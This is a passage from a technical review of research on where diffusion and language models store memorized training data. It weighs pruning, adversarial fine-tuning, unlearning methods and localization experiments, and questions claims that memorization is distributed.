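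They also looked for spikes in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They took a finished image, added a little noise, and ran the network once with an empty prompt. In one layer of an up block, they recorded each channel's largest activation and calculated the standard deviation across channels. A high value means a few channels stand out. On 500 memorized and 500 non-memorized images, this detected 96.1 percent of the memorized ones at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That matched the method of Wen and colleagues, which needs the prompt.

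The researchers also tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, some of which they had duplicated. The method detected 98.4 percent of the images this model had memorized. This makes it less likely that memorized images produce spikes because of their subject matter rather than because they were memorized.

The spike appears without a caption, so it can't depend on the route text takes into the network. If different triggers led to the same spike, that would favor an arrangement like the one-store network. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe pruning similarly, as removing "a single pathway" to the spiky state. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their view that memorization "appears to be distributed throughout the model", unless the state itself depends on weights throughout the network.

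A spike in the activity of a few units is local in one sense, but the weights that produce that activity, and the weights that turn it into a picture, may be spread across many layers. The spike might also result from recognizing the picture rather than recalling it from text, since the picture is still clearly visible in the input at the noise level tested. The standard deviation shows only that some channels stand out, not which ones. If all memorized images produce spikes in the same channels, the spike would be a general sign of memorization rather than a store for one photograph.

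Other results help to explain why many inputs could lead to the same picture. Zhang and colleagues examined how the network's output changes when its image input changes slightly. Near a memorized image, the output responded to very few kinds of change, and the main response was along the memorized image. They also tried to restyle pictures by adding activations associated with a new style. Ordinary pictures changed gradually, while memorized ones tended to change little at first and then abruptly once the added activations were strong enough.

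*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes a similar effect using basins of attraction, which are regions of starting points that lead a model to the same picture. Memorized pictures had larger basins than novel ones on average in all the datasets tested. "Spurious" pictures, which the models generated repeatedly although they were not in the training data, also had larger basins than novel ones. Both papers make it plausible that triggers are abundant, but they don't explain this directly because they study changes to images or internal activations rather than to text embeddings.

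### Changing activations after the text has entered

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations but did not alter them. Activation patching could test whether different triggers depend on the same internal state. A researcher would run the model twice from the same noise, once with a trigger and once with an unrelated caption, and copy activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer.

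Copying activations from the trigger's run into the caption's run tests whether they are enough to produce the photograph. This would not distinguish the two toy networks, because setting either store unit to 1 makes its network draw the picture. Copying in the other direction is more useful. The researcher would find a small group of units after cross-attention that one trigger needs, then run a second, unrelated trigger with those units' activations replaced by the caption's. If the photograph disappeared, both triggers would depend on the same units. If it stayed, the second trigger would have another way to produce it.

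Researchers could start by checking whether the 100 scattered triggers produce spikes in the same channels, and whether the spikes for other memorized images appear in different ones. They could then hold the spiking channels at ordinary levels and run DoRI again, using an equal number of random channels as a control.

The U-Net's design complicates such experiments. Its skip connections carry activations from the down blocks straight to the up blocks, so a signal can bypass a patched layer. Patching should also begin at the first denoising step, because once the image's outline has formed, the network receives information about the memorized photograph from the partly denoised image as well as from the text. Even if patching removed the photograph for every trigger, researchers would need to delete the weights around the patched units and check that the model could still generate other images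 before concluding that they had found where it stores the photograph.

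## Retraining the model to remove the image

Kowalczuk and colleagues also retrained the whole model against DoRI, so that embeddings that had produced a memorized photograph now produced other pictures. This method does not require finding the weights that store the photograph. After retraining, a 50-step search recovered far fewer verbatim images than it had after pruning. They see this result as further evidence that memorization is spread throughout the network, but the same training could also work if each photograph were stored in one place.

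### How the training works

The method, adversarial fine-tuning, needs substitutes for each memorized photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues made these "surrogate images" by giving the memorized captions to a model pruned with NeMo. The pruned model generated pictures with similar content and style but different details. Each photograph has several surrogates so that the model being fine-tuned doesn't memorize a single substitute instead.

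In each epoch, the program goes through all the memorized images. For each one, it first runs DoRI for 50 steps on the current model to find an embedding $y_{adv}$ that steers the model toward the photograph. The search starts from the caption in odd-numbered epochs and from random numbers in even-numbered ones. The program then makes three training updates with that embedding. For each update it picks a surrogate image $\tilde{x}$ and an ordinary LAION image $x'$ with its caption embedding $y'$, mixes noise into both images, and lowers the sum of two losses:

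$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t, t, y_{adv})\|_2^2 + \|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', y')\|_2^2$$

The first loss trains the model to generate surrogate images when given the embedding, and the second preserves its ability to generate everything else. The updates can change any of the weights. In the next epoch, DoRI searches the updated model for triggers that still produce the memorized image.

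Kowalczuk and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes 20 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, plus 10 seconds per image for each epoch. For 112 images and five epochs, that is a little over two hours.

### Other ways to make a model forget

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the method with three others. Two of them, ESD and Concept Ablation, come from concept unlearning. ESD trains the model to move away from what it would draw for a given prompt, and Concept Ablation trains it to respond to that prompt as it would to other prompts, called anchors. For the anchors, they used paraphrases of the memorized captions. For seven captions, every paraphrase they tried also produced the memorized photograph, so they could not use Concept Ablation on those images.

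The third method, SISS, aims to remove individual training images. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, set out to approximate a model retrained from scratch without those images. Suppose there are $n$ training images, $X$, and the developer wants to remove $k$ of them, $A$. The average loss on the remaining images is

$$L_{X\setminus A} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A$$

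A model fine-tuned on this loss alone forgets very slowly. SISS therefore multiplies the second term by $1+s$, which trains the model more strongly to do badly on the unwanted images. Training only to do badly on those images ruins the model. When Alberti and colleagues tried this on a model of celebrity faces, its FID rose from 30 to 334. To limit the damage, SISS sets $s$ so that the second term's gradient is about a tenth the size of the first term's.

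SISS stands for Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores. Importance sampling lets the method compute both terms in one pass through the network. According to *ReTrack* (2025), which proposes a rival method, this mainly saves computation, and the forgetting comes from pushing the model away from the unwanted images. Alberti and colleagues report that SISS mitigated memorization on nearly 90 percent of the Stable Diffusion prompts they tested.

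The table shows how the methods did on the 112 verbatim images. The unmodified model has an FID of 14.44.

| Method | Memorization rate, captions | Memorization rate, 50-step search | Median SSCD, 50-step search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 13.45 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 16.03 |
| SISS | not given | 0.39 | 0.60 | not given |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 13.61 |

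ESD and Concept Ablation suppressed many of the copies that captions produce, but the search recovered nearly all the images. More training would probably not have helped, since Kowalczuk and colleagues had already run both methods at least ten times longer than their inventors did.

The comparison with SISS is less clear. SISS needs examples of both copies and non-copies for each caption. The researchers could not produce these for nine of the 112 images, so they left those images untreated but counted them in the results. If the search recovered all nine, the rate among the treated images was about 0.34. SISS also had an easier task in one respect, because the researchers removed each photograph from a fresh copy of the original model, whereas adversarial fine-tuning removed all 112 from the same model. However, SISS made only 35 updates to each model, while five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning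 make about 1,680 if the program treats one photograph at a time.

Adversarial fine-tuning also worked well on other images. In Stable Diffusion v2.0, the search recovered 2 of the 32 images, and the FID rose slightly from 15.21 to 16.01. When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied the method to the 388 template images in v1.4, the search recovered the foreground of 7 percent of them, the same share as for images the model had never memorized.

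### Which parts of the training matter

Kowalczuk and colleagues also changed or left out parts of the method. These are the results on verbatim images after five epochs:

| Training | Memorization rate, captions | Memorization rate, 50-step search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 0.02 | 13.61 |
| 25-step searches during training | 0.00 | 0.12 | 14.33 |
| 100-step searches during training | 0.00 | 0.01 | 14.36 |
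| One update per embedding instead of three | 0.00 | 0.10 | 15.07 |
| No ordinary images | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.96 |
| No surrogate images | 0.86 | 0.98 | 14.45 |

Training without ordinary images removes the memorized photographs but makes the model's pictures much worse. Training without surrogate images is just fine-tuning on ordinary data, which hardly affects memorization at first. After ten epochs of this fine-tuning, the captions' rate had fallen to 0.06, but the search still recovered 96 percent of the images. After 30 epochs, the captions' rate was back up to 0.55.

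The ablations don't include training on surrogate images with the original captions instead of the searched embeddings, so we can't tell how much of the success depends on searching for triggers. However, longer searches during training did help.

The slight improvement in FID probably means little. The score was 15.66 after one epoch, 13.61 after five and 16.02 after 50, so the dip at five may just be noise. Other measures show some damage. PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, ranked the outputs of five models. The average rank, where lower is better, was 2.61 for the unmodified model, 2.97 for NeMo, 3.19 for adversarial fine-tuning and 3.49 for Wanda.

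On T2I-CompBench++, which tests how well pictures follow prompts about colors, shapes and positions, the fine-tuned model scored below the unmodified one on all eight parts and below Wanda on seven. Kowalczuk and colleagues nevertheless describe their fine-tuning method as significantly better than Wanda on all the benchmarks.

Adversarial fine-tuning did less harm to the pictures generated from paraphrases of the memorized captions than pruning 10 percent of the weights with Wanda did. Fine-tuning lowered the CLIP similarity between pictures and prompts only from 0.36 to 0.35.

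### Longer searches

Adversarial fine-tuning has an advantage in these tests because it trains the model against the same kind of search that the tests use. Testing with a longer search shows how far the protection extends. The next table gives memorization rates for searches that start from random numbers, again after five epochs of training.

| Length of searches during training | 50-step test | 100-step test | Median SSCD, 100-step test |
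|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 50 steps (standard) | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

For the standard model, doubling the length of the test raises the rate from 0.04 to 0.29. The model trained with 100-step searches might be similarly vulnerable to 200-step searches, but Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report that test.

For comparison, the false-positive rate for 100-step searches was 8 percent, but those searches started from captions, and the starting point can matter a lot. After one epoch, when the model had trained only against searches that start from captions, a 50-step search recovered 17 percent of the images when it started from captions and 44 percent when it started from random numbers. By the fifth epoch, those rates had fallen to 2 and 4 percent.

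If 0.08 is nevertheless about right, the estimate used earlier for pruning implies that about 23 percent of the photographs survived the standard training. The median score for the memorized photographs is 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for ordinary images, so most of them are no easier to recover than a picture the model never memorized, though a substantial minority are much easier.

With 100-step searches during training, there is no sign of surviving memories in the rate of 0.05. But the median of 0.38 is surprisingly low, since a model that had never trained on these photographs should score about the same on them as on other images, around 0.58. The training may have made the model avoid these photographs, or it may have made the search less effective for every picture. Running the search for ordinary photographs on the fine-tuned model would distinguish the two. If the model avoids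 only the removed photographs, anyone with a copy of one could infer from its unusually low score that the developer had removed it.

### Images that come back

Changing the weights again could also bring back a memorized image. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the treated model for one more epoch on 80,000 ordinary images. The memorization rate afterwards was 0.03, or about one more image than before. The pictures also improved, with the PickScore rank going from 3.19 to 2.74. This is encouraging, but the researchers used a low learning rate and did not train on pictures chosen to resemble the removed ones, which would be a harder test.

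Other deletion methods have held up less well when the model is changed later. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed 300 celebrity faces one after another from a model that takes no text. They counted a face as forgotten if its SSCD score was below 0.7 right after its removal, and checked it again after the last removal. By then, 8 percent of the forgotten faces had returned with SISS, 50 percent with the method from *ReTrack*, and 54 percent with EraseDiff, which trains the model to predict random noise for the unwanted images.

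These faces returned as a side effect of deleting others, without anyone trying to recover them. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) addresses the same problem by tracking the first deleted face through later deletions.

With Kim and colleagues' method, LASTING, the share that returned fell to 3 percent. Before each update, LASTING searches for a slightly altered version of the face that the model still denoises well. The update then trains the model to forget that version. This resembles adversarial fine-tuning, except that the search changes the image instead of the text embedding.

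These face experiments may measure the model's general ability to denoise faces rather than memorization. The scoring appears to follow Alberti and colleagues, who mixed noise into the training face, had the model clean it up, and compared the result with the original. At the noise level they used, the mixture is roughly half face and half noise, so even a model that had never seen the face might restore it fairly well. Some of the faces may therefore have returned because the model regained its general denoising ability, which earlier deletions had damaged.

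Kim and colleagues also tested LASTING on 30 memorized images in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using both original and modified captions. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) used 45 memorized prompts and trained the model to forget at only some denoising steps. Its training uses the embedding of the memorized prompt, so other triggers might still produce the images, as they did after ESD. SISS seems to be the only recent method for deleting individual images that anyone has tested against optimized text embeddings.

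*Memorization Removal as a Two-Player Game* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a defense by how much computation it takes to get the image out of the model. This would be better than testing with fixed captions. But the paper would count a defense as effective only if the computation grows exponentially with the attacker's resources, which is probably too strict. DoRI can make the unmodified model reproduce an ordinary photograph in about 500 steps, so even a model never trained on the image might fail. It would be fairer to compare the computation with what ordinary photographs require.

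### Does this show that memorization is distributed?

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that removal must work on the whole model because memorization is not confined to a subset of weights. Yet updating every weight can remove a photograph wherever the model stores it. In the toy example from the previous section, one network had a single store for the photograph and the other had two. If we train all the weights of either network on both triggers, it can learn to produce a surrogate image instead. Because retraining can succeed in both cases, we can't infer from its success how many stores a network had.

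Updating all the weights is not enough by itself. SISS also fine-tunes the whole U-Net, and the search still recovered 39 percent of the images. Fine-tuning on ordinary images alone left 98 percent recoverable after five epochs. The successful version instead trains on many triggers for each photograph and on surrogate images to replace it. Its success fits the finding that triggers are scattered across the embedding space, but that finding is about how the images can be accessed and gives little evidence about where the model stores them.

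Kowalczuk and colleagues cite another experiment in support of their view. They tried to make the training cheaper with LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weights $W$ fixed and learns a correction from two smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the correction has rank at most $r$, so it can change the layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. The researchers set $r$ to 128. They first applied LoRA to all the fully connected layers, then to the convolutional layers as well. In both cases, DoRI could still recover memorized images after 50 epochs. They concluded that memorization is "distributed across the entire model".

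But LoRA restricts the rank of the changes, and the second version applied them in nearly every part of the network, so its failure isn't evidence that a developer has to change more parts. If anything, it is another example of a global update that didn't work. The first version left out the convolutional layers, so comparing the two might have revealed something about location, but Kowalczuk and colleagues don't give the memorization rates for either.

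LoRA's limited rank may not explain its failure. In *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026), Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned a single image through rank-1 corrections to all the U-Net's weights outside the text cross-attention. Such corrections for 112 images would add up to a rank of at most 112 in each layer, which is below LoRA's limit of 128. The comparison is loose, because undoing memories from the original training may be harder than adding new ones. Still, LoRA could have failed for another reason, such as an unsuitable learning rate. The experiment also shows that a change can have rank 1 in each layer and still be spread across most of the network, so the rank of a change is a poor guide to its location.

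### Training one block at a time

A better test of location would be to repeat adversarial fine-tuning on one block of the U-Net at a time, with the other blocks frozen. In the toy network with one store, training only the weights that lead from the store to the pixels would replace the photograph for both triggers. In the network with two stores, the other trigger would still produce the photograph after training one store's weights.

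Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report this experiment, and nobody else seems to have published it. It would take only about a day on one graphics processor, since Stable Diffusion's U-Net has nine blocks and each run would take two to three hours.

If training one particular block removed the photographs and training any other did not, that would be good evidence that memorization is local at the level of blocks. If training each block on its own failed to remove them, the photographs might be spread across several blocks, or a single block might have too few weights for the new behavior. To test the second explanation, researchers could train as many weights as one block contains, but scattered throughout the network. If this removed the photographs, the number of weights would not explain the earlier failures.

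Success from retraining a single block could also be misleading. Every image passes through the last up block, which might learn to alter a photograph that earlier blocks had already generated. The photograph would then remain stored in the earlier blocks, and anyone with the original model could recover it by restoring the last block's weights.

Researchers could use the same kind of swap as a test that needs no further training. They would start with the fully fine-tuned model, restore the original weights of one block at a time, and run DoRI after each change. If the photographs returned only when one particular block was restored, the fine-tuning must have made a crucial change there. If they returned only after several blocks were restored, and it hardly mattered which ones, that would support distributed storage. Blocks from different versions of a model may work badly together, so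 they would also need to check that the mixed model could still draw ordinary pictures.

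## The same question in classifiers and language models

Researchers had already swapped layers between versions of image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, to test where the networks store information. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on three standard collections of small pictures after giving 10 percent of the pictures a random wrong label. Nothing about a picture of a frog predicts the label "truck", so a network that learns to answer "truck" for that picture must have memorized it.

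They then replaced one layer at a time with the same layer from earlier in training. Restoring the last few layers to their state before the network had learned most of the wrong labels barely reduced its accuracy on those labels, although earlier work had placed memorization in those layers. The layers that did matter differed between network designs and also tended to matter for correctly labeled pictures.

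Rewinding can mislead if layers learn at different speeds. The researchers therefore also reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer on correctly labeled pictures. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels, although the new layer had never trained on them, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels. Maini and colleagues point out that a failure to recover the labels would be inconclusive, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution.

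The same experiment would suit Stable Diffusion. Researchers could reset one block and retrain it on data that excludes a memorized photograph. If the model still generated the photograph, the block's original weights could not have been the only place it was stored.

### A few units for each wrong label

Maini and colleagues also looked for individual units, meaning a channel in a convolutional layer or a single weight in a fully connected one. For each of 1,000 wrongly labeled and 1,000 correctly labeled pictures, they searched for the unit whose removal would hurt that prediction most while sparing the others. They set that unit to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for wrong labels and 15.7 for correct ones. The units came from several layers, and their distribution over the layers was similar for both kinds of label. The researchers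 concluded that memorization is confined to a few units spread over many layers.

The count of five units may be low partly because a label among ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits to store, far less than a photograph. The network's general features presumably also support the true class, so the wrong label may lead by only a narrow margin, which removing a few units could erase. The low count could therefore reflect that narrow margin as well as compact storage.

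The researchers tested each label on its own picture, with a little noise added, and did not search for other inputs. Like the NeMo experiments, this test shows which units the network needs for a familiar input. The researchers also trained networks to confine memorization to preselected units, an approach that *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies to language models.

### A head that attends to rare words

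A language model generates text by predicting each token from those before it. Researchers usually count a training passage as memorized if the model, given the opening, continues it word for word. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs and compared its next 50 tokens with the original text. It reproduced all 50 for 442 paragraphs. For 12,422 others, it got at most ten right before its first mistake.

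To find the weights involved, they used an objective that makes a memorized paragraph $x^M$ less likely while keeping the model's predictions for ordinary paragraphs close to those of the original model:

$$-\mathcal{L}(x^M;\theta)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta,\,p_{\theta_0}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the memorized continuation, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions $p_\theta$ for ordinary paragraphs have moved from the original predictions $p_{\theta_0}$. The researchers trained only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This disrupted the memorized paragraphs at least as well as training all the weights, and changed the ordinary ones less. Training a random 0.1 percent did not work.

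The Wanda studies lack this kind of random control. But a weight's gradient measures how much a small change to the weight alters the objective, so the weights with the largest gradients should be the quickest to train, whether or not they store the text. The result shows that these weights strongly influence recitation, but it doesn't show that they store the paragraphs.

The largest gradients were in the value matrix of one attention head, head 2 in layer 1. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". In a separate test, replacing a single distinctive token in the opening with a random one could cut the number of correctly continued tokens by as much as 45. The head probably helps the model recognize which paragraph it is continuing. NeMo's neurons are also outputs of value matrices, mostly in early layers, where information about the text enters the image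 network. In both cases, it seems more natural to interpret these components as giving access to memorized content than as storing it.

Stoehr and colleagues describe the gradients inconsistently. In the abstract, they report larger gradients in the lower layers for memorized paragraphs than for other paragraphs, but they state the opposite in a caption. In the main text, they say that ordinary paragraphs have larger gradients overall, while memorized ones have more gradient flow in the lower layers. Most likely, memorized paragraphs have smaller total gradients, but a larger share of that total is in the lower layers.

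### Planting text in known weights

Nobody knows where GPT-Neo stores the paragraphs it has memorized, so a method that claims to find them can't be checked against a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created cases where the location was known. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older data. For each sentence, they chose 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons at random and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorized the sentence.

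A localization method then had to find the planted neurons. If $\Gamma$ is the planted set and $\hat\Gamma$ the method's selection, its recall is

$$\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

The two best methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, came from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask $m$ that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. In Slimming, the mask minimizes

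$$\ell(x;m)+\lambda\sum_l\|m^l\|_1$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the sentence $x$, the sum runs over the layers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favors small masks. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value toward 0 or 1. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the activation score multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. The table gives recall in percent for two of the models.

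| Method | GPT2-XL, top 1% | GPT2-XL, top 5% | Pythia-6.9B, top 1% | Pythia-6.9B, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 30 | 48 | 37 | 76 |
| Slimming | 19 | 41 | 40 | 67 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Activation score | 2 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| Random choice | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The activation score is very similar to the Wanda score, which Chavhan and colleagues used on the same kind of layer in Stable Diffusion. Across the four language models, the top 1 percent of neurons by activation score included only 2 to 8 percent of the planted neurons. The score did better when Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 0.1 percent of the neurons. A selection of that size included 8 to 34 percent of the planted neurons, compared with 46 to 56 percent for Hard Concrete.

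These figures don't apply directly to diffusion models, and Chavhan and colleagues also compared the scores with those for an empty prompt. But the figures are a reason to doubt that this type of score would find the weights that store a picture, even if only a few weights stored it.

Chang and colleagues also tested memories from ordinary training. They collected 505 memorized passages for each of two Pythia models, which also trained on the Pile, and 105 for GPT2-XL. They switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage, then measured the model's recall of that passage and the others. With Hard Concrete, switching off 0.5 percent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, or about 2,600, made it forget 57.7 percent of the target passage's tokens on average. By comparison, NeMo's median for a verbatim image was four neurons.

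All the methods had trouble erasing one passage without disturbing other memorized passages, and the researchers concluded that even the best methods find neurons that are not specific to a single memory. Similarly, when Chavhan and colleagues pruned the weights selected for ten captions, the model also stopped copying training images for hundreds of other captions. In both kinds of model, it is hard to tell whether many memories are stored in the same units or only depend on the same mechanism for recall.

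Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *LACUNA*, that works with individual weights instead of neurons. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on text that included details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap. None of the assigned weights came from the word embeddings, normalization layers or last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. A classifier could barely tell the assigned weights from ordinary ones, scoring 0.485 where guessing would score 0.438.

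Half the groups were to be deleted and half kept. Boglioni and colleagues found that current unlearning methods mostly changed the wrong weights, even when the information seemed to be gone from the models' answers, and attacks could recover it. A simple gradient-based method that was given the correct locations erased the information well and resisted those attacks.

The masks limit which weights can change when the model learns a person's details, but recall can still use the whole network. For example, the researchers later trained only the last two layers to answer questions in a fixed format, so recall depends partly on weights outside the planted ones. The experimenters also chose the locations at random, so benchmarks like these can test whether a method finds a store when one exists, but they can't show whether ordinary training creates one.

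### Twin models

The DoRI experiments don't include a control model trained without the photographs. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found a way to make such a control for language models with fairly little compute. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia checkpoint on the same data, except that they regularly replaced some of one copy's text with new passages. The passages came from web pages newer than the Pile, so the other copy had never seen them.

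Huang and colleagues first looked for the parts of a prompt that trigger recall. In a model with 160 million weights, they replaced the internal representation of one prompt token, at one layer, with the representation from random text, and checked whether the model still produced each memorized token. Some memorized tokens did not depend on the prompt in this way. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket, as it would in any text. They found no representation in the prompt that encoded a whole passage, and suggested that the model has memorized some of the tokens and predicts the rest using its general ability to model language.

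Replacing one representation at a time could miss some of the dependence, because two prompt tokens might carry the same signal, and replacing either one alone would then have no effect. But the twin that was not trained on the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly, which also supports the idea of filling in.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted activations from the model that had memorized the passages into its twin. This let them estimate how much of a layer's contribution to recall depended on weights that had changed when the model memorized them. For each layer, they measured how often the twin produced the next memorized token in three situations: when it received the layer's output from the other model ($p_{\text{out}}$), when it received only the input and computed the output with its own weights ($p_{\text{in}}$), and when it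 received neither ($p_{\text{none}}$). Their ratio is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

If $R$ is 1, the twin's layer works just as well, so the original layer needs no information specific to the passage. If $R$ is 0, the original layer's weights supply something that the twin's lack. The ratio was above 0.5 for most attention and feed-forward layers. It fell to about 0.3 in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4, and Huang and colleagues write that these "likely store memorized information".

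They nevertheless present their findings as a challenge to the view that memorization comes from specific weights. The findings give mixed support for this challenge. They are good evidence that recitation relies heavily on general language ability, and deleting that ability would damage the model. But a passage also contains details that general ability can't supply, and those details could be concentrated in a few early layers. The ratio also covers only the next token, and transplanting activations at a single location almost never made the twin produce four memorized tokens in a row.

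Huang and colleagues then tested three methods from Stoehr and colleagues and Chang and colleagues for making GPT-Neo 125M forget a passage. They used the original 50-token prompts and about 1,000 variations of each, made by moving the start or end of the prompt or replacing a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens the model still reproduced, counting only the best result among the variations.

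| Method | Original prompt | Start or end moved | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage, all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, only selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

As in the DoRI test, forgetting looks much better on the original input than on others. Real prompts are more convincing than optimized embeddings, because a synonym can't contain much of the missing passage. However, taking the best of so many attempts favors high scores. Some of the prompts with a moved end also include up to 20 tokens of the passage the model was supposed to forget, so the prompts with replaced words are better evidence.

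In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of larger models from scratch, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions added. They chose at random how often each added item appeared, from never to 256 times. They did not try to locate the memories, but others can test a method for doing so by running it on both models and checking whether it wrongly finds a memory in the one that never saw the text.

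### Lower layers or upper layers

The studies so far mostly point to early layers, but others point to late ones. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) try to explain the disagreement. They trained small image-recognition networks on the attention patterns of three Pythia models to test which ways of sorting memorized passages matched visible differences in those patterns. The best scheme separated passages that the model could largely guess from the prompt, such as repetitive text, from passages that it had to recall. Its lowest score for any class was 89.0 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for an existing four-class scheme.

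Dentan and colleagues found that the lower layers stood out for guessed passages, and attention between neighboring tokens in the upper layers stood out for recalled ones. The first result matches the head that Stoehr and colleagues found. Dentan and colleagues connect the second with work by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced verbatim memorization by deactivating attention blocks in the highest layers while preserving the model's performance. If this explanation is right, the studies disagree because each sampled a different mixture of guessed and recalled text.

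Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, provide a partial test, because they removed code and repetitive passages from their sample. They measured how each training update changed the loss on a memorized passage. If $\Phi$ is the gradient of that loss, averaged along the update, and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from one source, the resulting change is

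$$\mathcal{I}=-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

A source might be another copy of the passage, the rest of the training data, or weight decay. A negative value means the source helped the model memorize the passage. Because the formula is a sum over weights, it can also show which layers contributed.

The whole model contributed, but the contributions peaked in the lower layers, especially in the feed-forward parts. Since the passages were not repetitive, guessing from repetition can't fully explain the lower layers' role. Some passages could still count as guesses under Dentan and colleagues' definition, which also covers passages where about half the continuation is predictable in other ways.

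The two findings may not conflict. Dentan and colleagues looked for attention patterns that distinguish kinds of text in a finished model, and these patterns may not cause the recitation. Eichin and colleagues looked at where learning took place. A model could use early layers to recognize a passage and upper layers to link neighboring tokens as it recites. Disabling either would then stop the recitation, so the success of Menta and colleagues doesn't contradict the evidence for early layers. The findings would conflict only if someone claimed that one group of layers was solely responsible for the recitation.

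Dentan and colleagues classify the study by Huang and colleagues inconsistently. In one passage they cite it as evidence for the upper layers, and in another they group it with the evidence for early layers, where Huang and colleagues report their lowest values of $R$.

### One head, or the whole model

Eichin and colleagues describe memorization as distributed, but they could stop it with a very small intervention. They ranked the internal weights of Pythia-1B by how much each had contributed to memorizing the sampled passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The model almost stopped reciting those passages, while its loss on ordinary passages rose by less than 0.1. The smallest effective share they report is 0.00002, which is about 20,000 of the model's roughly one billion weights if it is a fraction, or 200 if it is a percentage. The paper does not make clear which is meant.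 Disabling a single attention head also worked in models up to this size.

It matters which figure is right because it affects whether the weights could store the text themselves. The sample contained 64 memorized passages, each with a 32-token continuation, or about 2,000 tokens. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments on books, an optimized vector had to supply about three bits per token, so the passages might need around 6,000 bits. Two hundred 16-bit weights hold only 3,200 bits, which would be too few, while 20,000 could hold the text easily. Even so, a small set of weights that stops the recall of so many passages at once looks more like a shared recall mechanism than 64 separate stores.

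This result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' view that suppressing memorization without harming the model will be very difficult, but much of the conflict disappears when suppression is distinguished from removal. Eichin and colleagues tested the original 32-token prompts, report no search for other prompts that still produce the memorized text, and say the effects on robustness are unclear. Huang and colleagues used altered prompts and found that forgetting was much less complete. The remaining disagreement is about side effects, and running the altered prompts on Eichin and colleagues' models would do much to settle it.

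The studies also differ in what they count as memorized and in how they test a change:

| Study | What counts as memorized | What the researchers altered | Input used to test the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | A random wrong label | A few channels or weights | The same image, with slight noise |
| Stoehr and colleagues | 50 exact tokens after a 50-token prompt | 0.1% of the weights | The same prompt |
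| Chang and colleagues | 48 nearly exact tokens after 32 | Neurons in each layer | The same prompt |
| Huang and colleagues | The longest exact run of tokens | Activations, or weights chosen by earlier methods | Altered prompts for the forgetting tests |
| Eichin and colleagues | 32 exact tokens after 32 | A few weights or one head | The same prompt |

Most of the evidence for small, effective interventions comes from tests on the original input. The same is true of NeMo and Wanda.

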